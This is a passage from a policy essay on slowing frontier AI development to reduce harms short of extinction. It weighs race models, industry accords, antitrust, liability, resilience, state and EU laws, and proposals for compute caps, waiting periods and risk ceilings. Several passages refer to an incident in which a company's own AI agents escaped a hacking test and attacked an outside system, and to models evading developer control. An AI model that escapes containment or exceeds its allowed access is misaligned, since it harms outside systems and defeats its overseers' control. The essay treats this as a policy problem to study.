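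Carlsmith worries most that a real-world slowdown could concentrate power in a single project or alliance, or make democracies lose their lead over authoritarian states. He guesses that risks such as biological weapons and mass unemployment strengthen the case for restraint, but he does not analyse them. He also finds it unclear whether restraint makes concentrated power more or less likely. A slowdown might therefore reduce one of the lesser harms while increasing another, the concentration of power.

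Cooperation is also harder without the threat of extinction. Carlsmith argues that two rival countries may each prefer to go slowly as long as the other does, because winning the race is not worth a large extra risk of extinction. If the worst outcome is an expensive accident, the winner may keep most of the gains while much of the damage falls on others, so each country is more tempted to race whatever its rival does.

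His support for "building the brakes", or creating the ability to slow down if later evidence justifies it, is the part of his essay that holds up best without the risk of extinction. This ability is an option, and it can be valuable even if society never uses it. If there is a 10% chance that evidence in 2028 will show a slowdown to be worth $100 billion more than it costs, the ability to impose one then is worth up to $10 billion, before discounting. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked for much the same thing.

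## Whether voluntary restraint, liability or better defences would be enough

Premise 3 of the argument is that AI companies will not voluntarily do enough about large-scale harms. If they would, or if lawsuits and better defences could deal with the rest, society would not need an industry-wide slowdown.

### Why companies race

An AI company keeps the profit from releasing a model early but bears only part of any harm the model causes. Economists call the harm that falls on other people an externality. The company also has reason to hurry because it may lose customers to rivals if it slows down alone.

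Suppose two firms compete for a market worth $100 billion. They split it evenly if they move at the same speed, but a firm that races while its rival goes slowly takes $70 billion. Each firm that races creates a 10% chance of a $600 billion disaster, an expected loss of $60 billion. Each of the two firms bears $5 billion of that, and everyone else bears $50 billion.

| Choices | Firm A ($bn) | Firm B ($bn) | Everyone else ($bn) |
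|---|---|---|---|
| Both go slowly | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| A races, B goes slowly | 65 | 25 | −50 |
| A goes slowly, B races | 25 | 65 | −50 |
| Both race | 40 | 40 | −100 |

A and B are each $15 billion better off racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and end up with $40 billion each, although they would have had $50 billion each if both had gone slowly.

The firms in this example would welcome a common rule only because they bear some of the harm themselves. If other people bore all of it, each firm would earn $50 billion whether both raced or both went slowly, so neither would gain from an agreement. Extinction would kill a company's owners along with everyone else, whereas a company may survive a botnet or an epidemic with most of its value intact. People who think extinction is unlikely should therefore expect less voluntary restraint than people who fear it.

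Rivalry can also remove the option value of waiting, because a firm that waits may lose the market to a rival. Tan's *The Suicide Region* uses this kind of race to explain why the United States and China are speeding up investment in AI even though both acknowledge that it could cause a global catastrophe.

### Race models without extinction

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of being first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Safety lowers the risk of "doom" but slows the firm down. In the model, as more firms enter the race, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed, and the risk rises.

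When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it joined the race, so firms "may as well participate" and hope to win.

That result probably does not hold without the possibility of extinction, because it requires a disaster that would harm the firm more than winning would benefit it, and few recoverable disasters would. The effect of adding firms should still hold, since it requires only a reward for being first and a trade-off between speed and safety.

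In the model, with few firms, giving each more resources can make AGI safer when it arrives, because they spend some of the extra on safety. The effect reverses above the critical number of firms. If firms still have a positive expected payoff when harms are recoverable, as seems likely, limiting their compute could delay AI and still make it more dangerous when it arrives.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates the externality from the contest for commercial leadership. In his model a racing lab accepts another month of delay only if

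V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Here V is the amount by which a month of delay reduces the accumulated danger, N is the number of labs, and r is the monthly discount rate. κ is how much arriving earlier improves a lab's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. If one rule binds every lab, no lab gains a lead by speeding up, and the labs together accept the delay whenever V ≥ r.

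With three labs and Gan's other inputs, a racing lab accepts a month of delay only if it cuts the accumulated danger by at least 8.3 percentage points. Under a common rule, a cut of 0.25 points is enough. The race lasts 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe, while development under the common rule takes 69 months and carries a 6% risk. These figures illustrate the mechanism but do not measure it, because Gan chose the strength of the contest, κ, so that the model would reproduce an assumed 18-month race. If the risk at full speed is 25%, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%. If the risk at full speed is below about 12%, no value of κ reproduces the assumed race, so the figures do not apply to someone whose estimate is 2%.

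In this model, a catastrophe destroys everything the labs stand to gain. If each disaster instead cost them a tenth of it, both thresholds would be ten times as high. Labs acting together would slow down only if each month of delay cut the danger by 2.5 percentage points, and in the 75% scenario they would accept a risk of roughly 30% instead of 6%. Without the threat of extinction, then, labs still have an incentive to race, but they mostly lose their own incentive to agree on a safe pace. A common rule for recoverable harms has to account for losses to the public, which the labs would leave out.

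### What companies do voluntarily

Companies do accept some measures that burden them little. OpenAI joined Anthropic in committing to embedded evaluators, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). On 29 September 2026 the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised internal controls on their models, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord sets no penalties and does not address the speed of development.

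Gan argues that the accord can therefore reduce risk but will not slow the race. In his model, if every lab raised safety research from 5% to 25% of its compute, racing labs would also raise capability research from 50% to 75%, and the risk would fall from 75% to 54%. He probably overstates the rise in capability research, because the modelled labs earn nothing from customers during the race and so lose no revenue when they divert compute from serving them. The worry is still reasonable, since a company that feels safer has less reason to go slowly.

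Gan also finds one way to slow the race without a rule on speed. If every lab published its capability research immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the coordinated pace. But he models the danger from misaligned AI. Anyone more worried about hackers and bioterrorists, who could also use the published research, has good reason to reject this solution.

### Stopping alone

In autumn 2026 the essayist Scott Alexander started a dispute about unilateral restraint with his post "Against SURA". SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", his label for the view that safety-minded companies and countries should stop even if they expect others to continue, and that worried employees should resign. In a reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), Alexander wrote that his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second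 is a pause among the most safety-minded companies.

His objection is about what happens if both of those fail. As Mowshowitz (2026) summarises it in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, a global pause probably won't happen, so many of the good outcomes will come from careful companies that reach dangerous capabilities first and use their lead to work on safety. A careful company that stops now gives up that lead.

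Decker agrees with Alexander and applies the argument to smaller disasters. He would not be surprised if people using AI did billions of dollars of damage, but he calls this "a big mess, not the end of civilization". He would save the lead for a more dangerous time, and compares a pause now to OpenAI's 2019 decision to hold back GPT-2, which looks silly in hindsight. He accepts a weak version of premise 1 but still rejects a pause. This fits the worked example above, where a $500 billion disaster with a 2% yearly chance justified a cheap rule but not a slowdown.

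Decker also argues that nobody can ever prove an AI system is safe, so a pause until researchers solve alignment would never end. This is a good objection to a pause meant to rule out extinction, but a weaker one to a pause for repairing the barriers around AI agents, because engineers can test whether agents still escape.

Mowshowitz thinks Alexander's strongest point is that a global pause is unlikely, but he expects reasonable unilateral pauses to do more good than harm. Irving replies that one company can define a pause around its own teams, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with everyone else. He is less confident that companies would agree in advance to a conditional pause, because they would have to act on ambiguous evidence about how rivals will respond. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects on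 moral grounds. He thinks people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same, and that a plan for the good companies to build dangerous AI first is in practice the same as open nationalist acceleration.

The two race models differ on how rivals would react to one firm's restraint. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors expect a convincing commitment to safety by one firm to make its competitors slow down too. In Gan's model, a small act of restraint can make rivals slow down or speed up, depending on the size of the prize. When one of the three labs in his model almost stops capability research, the other two cut theirs from 50% of compute to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, which is about a quarter of the reduction a common rule would achieve.

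For lesser harms, unilateral restraint is more useful against accidents than against misuse. OpenAI's own agents carried out the July attack, so it would not have happened if OpenAI had stopped training and testing such agents, whatever its rivals did. But if one company holds back, a would-be bioterrorist can use another company's model.

### Agreements and antitrust law

An agreement among several companies would achieve more, but it may be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade unreasonably. On 18 September 2026 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had agreed to improve their products more slowly. The plaintiffs want an injunction and triple damages, as Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*.

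The plaintiffs' evidence consists almost entirely of public statements. Amodei had written that some safety discussions would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for one, and OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, then confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs do not claim that the safety concerns are fake. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they also accept that each company may slow down by itself. If they win, companies will still be free to restrain themselves individually, but in Gan's model this achieves much less than a common rule.

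AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

Most of the antitrust specialists quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, though many wanted guidance from the enforcement agencies. Several thought that courts could handle genuine safety cooperation under the "rule of reason", which requires a judge to examine how an agreement affects competition. One warned that industries have long used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Another doubted that the law allows courts to excuse harm to competition because of safety benefits, citing a Supreme Court decision about professional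 engineers. These doubts are most serious for an agreement on the pace of development, because it works by reducing competition. An agreement on how to test models is much easier to defend.

Even if antitrust law allowed companies to agree on a slowdown, some might stay out. ABC News reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has resisted the idea of a coordinated slowdown. A statute could bind Meta too, and it would avoid most of the antitrust problem because companies would be obeying the law instead of making a deal with one another.

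### Liability and insurance

Courts can reduce the externality by making companies pay for the harm they cause. In the two-firm example, a lead is worth $20 billion, so racing stops being profitable once a firm expects to bear more than $20 billion of the $60 billion expected loss it creates. Liability can therefore work even if it covers only part of the harm. Gan's model gives this some support, because the risk in it would fall from 75% to 33% if each lab counted all the danger its own research creates for the labs, while still competing for the prize.

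But a company cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose each firm in the example has assets of $150 billion. A firm that causes the $600 billion disaster goes bankrupt but loses only $150 billion. Its expected loss is 10% × $150 billion, or $15 billion, so racing is still profitable. Once the damages exceed the firm's assets, a disaster ten times as bad costs it nothing extra, so liability gives it no further reason to prevent the worst outcomes. Extinction is the extreme case, since nobody would be left to sue. Recoverable disasters leave victims and working courts, so liability is a more serious alternative for people who think extinction is unlikely.

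#### Punitive damages

The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that companies pay punitive damages, on top of compensation, when they cause a small accident through conduct that could have caused a disaster too large to insure. A company would then pay for the larger risk while it still had the money.

In the example, the firm's expected cost is $5 billion too low to make racing unprofitable. If the same conduct has a 50% chance of causing a minor accident, a court could make up the difference by awarding $10 billion in punitive damages after that accident. But if the accident did $10 million of damage, the award would be 1,000 times the compensation. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court wrote that few awards well above a single-digit multiple of the compensation would be constitutional. Courts would have to far exceed that guideline for the proposal to have its full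 effect.

#### Compulsory insurance

A law could instead require AI companies to buy insurance, so that victims could collect more than the company owns. With $50 billion of cover, the firm's expected cost would rise to 10% of $200 billion, or $20 billion, the point at which racing is no longer profitable.

Liability insurance would slow AI companies only if the premium depended on how each company behaves. A company racing to build more powerful AI would have a reason to slow down if its insurer charged it $5 billion more than a cautious competitor. Insurers would struggle to set the right difference because they have no history of AI disasters to learn from. They may also refuse to cover the largest losses. The United States has required nuclear operators to carry financial protection since 1957, but the same law limits their liability because private insurers would not cover the worst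 accident.

#### Proof of causation

Victims also have to prove that a particular company caused their losses. If they can do so only one time in five, the company's expected cost falls from $15 billion to $3 billion. Compulsory insurance has the same weakness, because a liability insurer pays only when the insured company is liable. Larger damages can make up for some of the cases that victims lose, but only up to what the company and its insurer can pay.

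A company's liability is easiest to prove when its own AI agents do the damage and it has records of their actions. After an engineered epidemic, investigators might never find the attacker. Even if they did, the company could argue that the attacker had used several models and a textbook, and would have succeeded without its help. Liability for job loss is even harder to establish, because selling software that replaces workers is usually lawful.

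A legal duty to keep records and share them with investigators would make lawsuits more effective, so liability works better alongside regulation than as a substitute for it. One of the Chamber of Commerce's antitrust experts went further and recommended regulation in advance, arguing that the major developers had already shown they lack the right incentives.

### Resilience and sector rules

Another option is to leave AI development mostly alone and make society harder to damage. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which were transformative but remained under human control. They argue that AI's largest economic and social effects will take decades, because people need time to turn new methods into products and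 adopt them. This would also give institutions time to adapt.

In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's main policy goals are to reduce uncertainty and build resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm. They do not support drastic measures based on the difficulty of controlling a superintelligence. They argue that such measures will "make things much worse" if AI turns out to be a normal technology, because its downsides, such as inequality, will probably resemble those of earlier technologies.

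The claim that drastic measures backfire is plausible for a strict licensing system. If only three companies could legally train frontier models, they could charge more and gain political influence, and a flaw in one model would affect a large share of users. The claim is much less plausible for a duty to report incidents, which would help with Narayanan and Kapoor's own goal of reducing uncertainty. For a slowdown, its plausibility is somewhere in between. A limit on pace that applies equally to everyone need not reduce the number of companies, but it would delay benefits and might protect whoever was ahead when it began.

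The case for slowing AI because of harms short of extinction does not depend on superintelligence, so their argument does not apply to it directly. But the slowdown would have the same side effects, which are harder to justify when the expected harm from AI is smaller.

Sector rules make resilience a legal requirement. A law requiring DNA sellers to screen orders works whichever AI model a customer has consulted, including a foreign model or one that runs on the customer's own computer. A slowdown at American companies could do nothing about either. Security standards for hospitals and power companies also work regardless of which model an attacker uses.

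Slow adoption of AI protects against some harms more than others. It matters a great deal for job loss, because a model cannot displace workers until employers adopt it. But an attacker needs only one capable model, however slowly everyone else adopts AI. The July attack came from internal tests, so it did not depend on adoption at all.

#### Recursive self-improvement

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 keynote to AI researchers, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. He takes that possibility seriously but is "not particularly losing sleep over it". He argues that no milestone inside a laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work.

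This is a good argument about employment, where adoption takes time. It is much less reassuring about cyberattacks and agent accidents, because a company could run greatly improved agents the day it finished training them. The development Narayanan treats as an exception also worries Amodei and the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*. They could accept Narayanan's account of AI so far and still want the means to slow down before that development happens.

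#### The time it takes to build defences

The usual reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that resilience takes time to build. Vitalik Buterin describes the view that AI, even if it never takes over, will very soon create security, political and biological problems, and that society's infrastructure needs much more time to adapt to them.

Suppose hospitals need 24 months to install a defence and AI makes the corresponding attack practical in 12. The hospitals are then exposed for 12 months. If a slowdown means the attack takes 18 months to become practical, the exposure falls to six months. By Lifland's estimates, the waiting periods now under discussion would gain less than six months, so they would shorten the exposure by less.

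A slowdown can also delay defences. If hospitals are waiting for a better AI system to find and repair flaws in their software, slower progress delays that system as well as the attackers' tools. The reply is therefore weakest for automated software repair and strongest for defences that depend on people, buildings or legislation. Hospitals have to hire staff and replace old equipment, and vaccine makers have to build factories, however capable the best model is.

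### Which harms each alternative covers

The table compares the alternatives by harm. The ratings are judgements based on the evidence above.

| Harm | Most useful alternative | Main weakness | What a slowdown could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent accidents | Liability, since records can show the cause | Damages may exceed the company's assets | Time to improve containment before agents become more capable |
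| Cyberattacks by people | Better security and automated repair | Hospitals and local governments adopt them late | Some time, but it may also delay the defenders' tools |
| Biological attack | DNA screening and public health defences | New laws and factories take years | Some time, but existing models already give some help |
| Severe job loss | Training and income support | Governments may respond slowly | A more gradual change, if it also slows adoption |
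| Political manipulation | Disclosure and open debate | Hidden persuasion is hard to trace | Little, since current models already persuade well |
| Concentration of power | Competition and limits on government use | Those with power may resist the limits | Uncertain: it could also protect the leading companies |

Narayanan and Kapoor's approach works best against biological attacks and political manipulation, where the useful defences work whichever model an attacker uses. It also works well against most cyberattacks once organisations have had time to install protection.

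The strongest argument for a slowdown concerns accidents with a company's own agents. Outside defences help less against these accidents because an attack can come from a model nobody outside the company has seen. Companies also have commercial reasons to keep testing more capable agents. But a law requiring reliable containment before such tests could address the danger directly, without slowing companies that complied. The case for a slowdown then depends on whether companies could comply at the current pace of development.

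## What binding rules and a slowdown would require

American state laws on AI mostly require the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. No state yet requires an AI company to prove that its agents cannot escape from a test. Stricter proposals would let a government block a model, limit how fast companies improve their models, or stop that work.

### Laws in force or enacted

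California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest requirements apply to those with over $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, including the risk from models they use only internally. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but the law gives nobody the power to stop a model.

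The statute defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will "materially contribute to the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also happen in one of three ways:

- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
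- With no meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers with over $500 million in revenue will have to report an incident within 72 hours, and a first violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which it defined as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the prohibition and lowered the harm threshold by bringing the definition close to California's.

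Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. An auditor can check whether a company follows its published framework, which outsiders cannot do just by reading it.

The European Union's AI Act has a much lower threshold and gives its regulator more power. A "serious incident" can be the death of one person, serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must also assess and reduce "systemic risk", which the act defines without setting a minimum number of deaths or dollar amount of damage. Since August 2026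 the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026).

Fifty people are about one 160-millionth of the world's population, so legislators did not need a view on extinction to vote for a threshold that low. By voting for it, they accepted the argument from lesser disasters, at least for duties that burden companies little. The thresholds are not evidence that such disasters are likely. They also leave out job loss, political persuasion and the concentration of power, harms discussed above that fit none of California's three routes.

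#### What counts as an incident

These laws may not cover the July attack on Hugging Face. California's list of critical safety incidents includes stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and loss of control, but only if someone is hurt. It also includes actual harm from a catastrophic risk. The July attack injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion of damage. It would count only under the remaining heading, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. That heading excludes behaviour in a test designed to provoke it, so lawyers could argue about whether a hacking exercise counts as such a test.

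European law has a similar gap. The Commission's guidelines treat cybersecurity breaches as reportable, but the Institute for Law & AI points out in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that neither the guidelines nor the accompanying Code of Practice binds companies or courts. The AI Act also exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market.

The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) raises the same problem about a proposed federal framework that uses the phrase "critical safety incident". In 2022 Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, and four years later officials still had not settled on a definition of a reportable incident. A legislature could avoid much of this trouble by requiring reports of any unauthorised access to an outside system, whether or not it does damage. Near misses take little effort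 to report and are the best evidence regulators will have before a disaster.

### From promises to duties

The White House accord of September 2026 covers many of the same dangers without creating a legal duty. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the signatories promised to monitor their models for cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical risks, and to ensure that the models do not hack other systems in unintended ways. They also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Amodei, who signed it, told reporters it was only "a start", according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The text leaves room for later laws, and the six signatories would find it hard to oppose a law with the same content.

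In November Amodei outlined five principles for such a law. The first would require companies to assess the risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model or using one internally, and to publicly disclose serious incidents. The second would require tests by government agencies or by organisations they license. The third would make embedded evaluators compulsory at every frontier company. Lifland supports all three. The timing in the first principle matters most for preventing accidents, because a check just before release would have come too late to prevent the July attack.

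Anthropic had already proposed in June which companies a federal law should cover. Quartz (2026) reports that the rules would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure, if the developer earns over $500 million from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research and development. The spending test would cover a well-funded laboratory that has nothing to sell yet, while a small start-up would stay exempt. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* asks for regular risk reports and at least one independent evaluator, in addition to the frameworks and test results that California and New York already require developers to publish.

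In passages that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei writes that federal law should mainly set a minimum standard, so that states can go further in most areas. He also writes that a company that complies with federal law should still be liable for harm it causes through carelessness.

### The power to block a model

A test protects the public only if someone can act on the result. In the framework that the Institute for Security and Technology criticised, a federal testing office called CAISI would evaluate frontier models before release but could not block them. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, so the testing requirement would depend on the office having enough staff to finish on time.

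Amodei's second principle goes further and would let the government block commercial releases, as well as internal training and use, if they posed "an unacceptable risk to the public". He wants a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland doubts that any process can avoid contested judgement calls while the science of risk assessment is so immature, but he would rather have the government make them than the companies.

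Much depends on the meaning of "unacceptable". In October, Politico obtained a draft bill by Anthropic that would have let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Some AI safety advocates were "viscerally angry" and argued that the bill would make dangerous models harder to stop. Anthropic promised to revise it, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

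The numbers are close to California's but are used for a different purpose. Investigators can count the dead after an accident, but officials deciding whether to block a release have to predict the harm, so a blocking rule needs a probability as well as a size. A 1% chance of $1 billion in damage is an expected loss of $10 million, which is too little to justify holding back a model that millions of people would use. A 1% chance of 100,000 deaths is an expected loss of $14.2 billion at the US Department of Transportation's value per death, which could justify a long delay. If the law instead required officials to show that a disaster was more likely than not, they could block almost nothing, because few forecasters would give any single model a 50% chance of causing one.

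Amodei's fifth principle, which he calls pacing the frontier, partly avoids this difficulty. Once a model reached a certain level of capability, the company could not train or release it without corresponding improvements in safety and security. Officials would need to measure the model's capabilities and protections, which is easier than predicting how many people it will kill. Because the rule would slow only companies whose protections had fallen behind, it is the proposal closest to a containment law that does not restrict compliant companies.

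### A waiting period

The fourth principle would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement through the waiting period of 60 to 90 days discussed earlier. A significant jump in capability would trigger the wait, which would end automatically unless an agency extended it.

*How to pace the US frontier*, which the AI Futures Project published in August, suggests a much stricter version, in which companies would have to wait perhaps nine months after a model finishes training before using it for AI research. The project notes that such a rule has the largest effect if AI research is about to accelerate sharply. People who doubt that it is may therefore accept the rule, since they would expect it to change little. The rule should also appeal to people who doubt that AI will cause extinction, since they can support it without first settling how fast AI will improve.

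But a waiting period gives poor protection against misuse. The AI Futures Project expects companies to release models to the public before using them for their own research, and welcomes this because it would give society more time to respond. A would-be bioterrorist could also use the new model during those months. The rule also would not have prevented the July attack, because the agents were taking hacking tests, not designing their successors.

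### Limits on research compute

A government could also slow AI by limiting the compute that companies spend on improving it. The AI Futures Project suggested in August that companies use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. A regulator would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, so the proposal would require companies to publish the code and results of their safety work. A company that used its safety compute to improve its products would then be paying for research that its rivals could use too.

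Companies might avoid running safety experiments on their best code if publication required them to reveal it. The project would therefore begin with a 5% minimum for safety, allow some redactions, and raise the minimum once the arrangement produced more safety research than capability gains.

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, replace the two minimums with one cap. They start with disclosure:

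1. The company logs every job on its chips, including who ran it and how long it took.
2. It converts time on different chips into a common unit, such as hours on an Nvidia H100.
3. It sorts the jobs, using both AI and human judgement. Any job that makes models more capable counts as capabilities research, even if it also makes them safer.
4. It publishes the totals, and an independent auditor verifies them.

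Larsen and Dean illustrate the shift with a company whose capabilities research falls from 64% of its compute to 19%. The figures are rounded.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", the very rapid progress they expect once AI automates AI research, by one year. For the company in the table, the cap would cut capabilities research by about three-quarters. The delay is limited partly because the cap is a percentage of total compute. If the company doubled its total compute every year, 15% of the total would equal its old research budget after about 25 months.

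The one-year delay is also specific to that milestone, and closer dangers would be delayed less. If the cap halved the speed of progress from January 2027, agents capable of Amodei's botnet that would otherwise appear in March 2027 would appear in May, and those that would otherwise appear in September would appear in May 2028. Larsen and Dean think that a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use it to prepare something more durable. A year could be long enough for hospitals to install better security, but not in time for attacks that were already about to become possible.

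Anyone who supports a slowdown to prevent disasters short of extinction should be uneasy about where the freed compute goes. In the example, customers receive 2.7 times as much compute as before. If misuse and job displacement grow with use, the plan could increase both at first, even while it delays better models. The AI Futures Project designed its proposals mainly to reduce the risk of extinction, and mentions misuse and job loss only as other reasons for pacing. To limit those harms, more of the freed compute should go to safeguards and safety research than to customers.

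### A ceiling on risk

The fourth option in *How to pace the US frontier* would limit risk directly. Outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate the danger from each company's future operations, and the government would average their estimates and set a maximum. The AI Futures Project gives 1% existential risk per month as an example. A company could meet the limit by slowing down, using a safer type of AI, improving its monitoring or tightening control over its agents.

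This ceiling would achieve nothing if the assessors considered extinction unlikely. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' median estimate of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, less than half of one month's allowance. The project says the best versions would also limit smaller catastrophes. In the worked example above, the assumed yearly chance of a $500 billion cyberattack or agent accident was 2%. If five companies contributed equally to that risk, a regulator could halve it by limiting each to 0.2% a year.

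Assessors would still be guessing, but regulators could more easily check their guesses about lesser harms. The project argues that assessments of existential risk must look forward, because nobody can learn from an irreversible failure. Recoverable harms leave a record that regulators can compare with the predictions. If an assessor predicts that an agent will escape once every ten years and three escapes happen in the first year, the regulator can stop relying on that assessor.

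The project called a well-run risk ceiling its best guess at the ideal system, but warned that companies would pressure assessors and that a government could use the assessors' subjective judgements to punish a company it disliked. By December Lifland was arguing for caps on research compute instead. A compute cap applies the same percentage to everyone, so it is harder to manipulate, but it slows a careful company as much as a careless one.

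### Pauses and a ban

The AI Futures Project also describes a development pause that the US government could impose with little preparation. Companies would have to devote all their compute to serving customers, leaving none for training. They could still stockpile training data beforehand, and their engineers could find ways to run existing models more cheaply. The project considers the pause a stopgap until the government has rules that allow training to resume.

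The most severe measure before Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. One objection, made in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, 2026), is that the bill's terms would cover systems people already use.

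The bill fits the argument from lesser disasters badly. It mainly targets superintelligence, but current models already give attackers some help, and the agents in the July attack were not superintelligent. A pause and a broad definition of precursors would affect lesser harms, but they would cost more than the slowdown in the worked example, which already needed a nearly 2% yearly chance of a Covid-scale disaster to break even. In November Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. Such a ban would be closer to Amodei's speed limit.

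### Matching measures to harms

The table rates the main measures by the harm they would reduce. The ratings are judgements, and they assume that companies comply.

| Measure | Misuse by customers | Accidents in testing or internal use | Job loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published frameworks and incident reports | Little direct effect | Little direct effect, but others can learn from near misses | None |
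| Tests, with power to block | Strong for new models | Strong if the tests come before internal use | Little |
| Deployment pause | Strong for new models | None, since testing continues | Delays new tools |
| Waiting period before AI research | Little | Some, by slowing the growth of capabilities | Little at first |
| Cap on capabilities research | Little, and perhaps worse at first | Some, for the same reason | May be faster at first, then slower |
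| Development pause | Little for current models | Some, but existing agents can still escape | Slower in the long run |

None of these measures affects models that people have already downloaded, so governments still need the outside defences discussed above.

Anthropic is trying both kinds of pause, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. It has suspended the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improve. It has also postponed the first stage of training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the models' alignment and protect their weights from theft. Anthropic is right to use the release pause to limit misuse by customers and the training delay to limit theft and accidents. But the training delay doesn't contain the models Anthropic already has,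 so the company also needs secure testing.

### What should start and end a pause

Anthropic's pauses depend on its own judgement. It will extend the training delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, but each extra week costs it money, and it decides what counts as progress. A law would need a condition an outsider could check.

The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive pacing should start by the time a company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI. Its members' median forecasts for that milestone range from 2027 to 2030. They acknowledge that officials might not agree AI had reached it until AI had already passed more dangerous milestones. This is a sensible trigger for someone who fears an AI takeover, but it is of little use for judging the risk of epidemics or botnets.

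For misuse, a better trigger for a deployment pause would be a laboratory trial in which AI significantly helped novices with dangerous biology. The trial with 153 novices would not have justified a pause for the models it studied, but a larger trial with current models might. For accidents, a pause on the affected tests could start whenever agents reached an outside system without permission. The July attack would have triggered this pause well before anyone agreed on how much damage a future attack might do.

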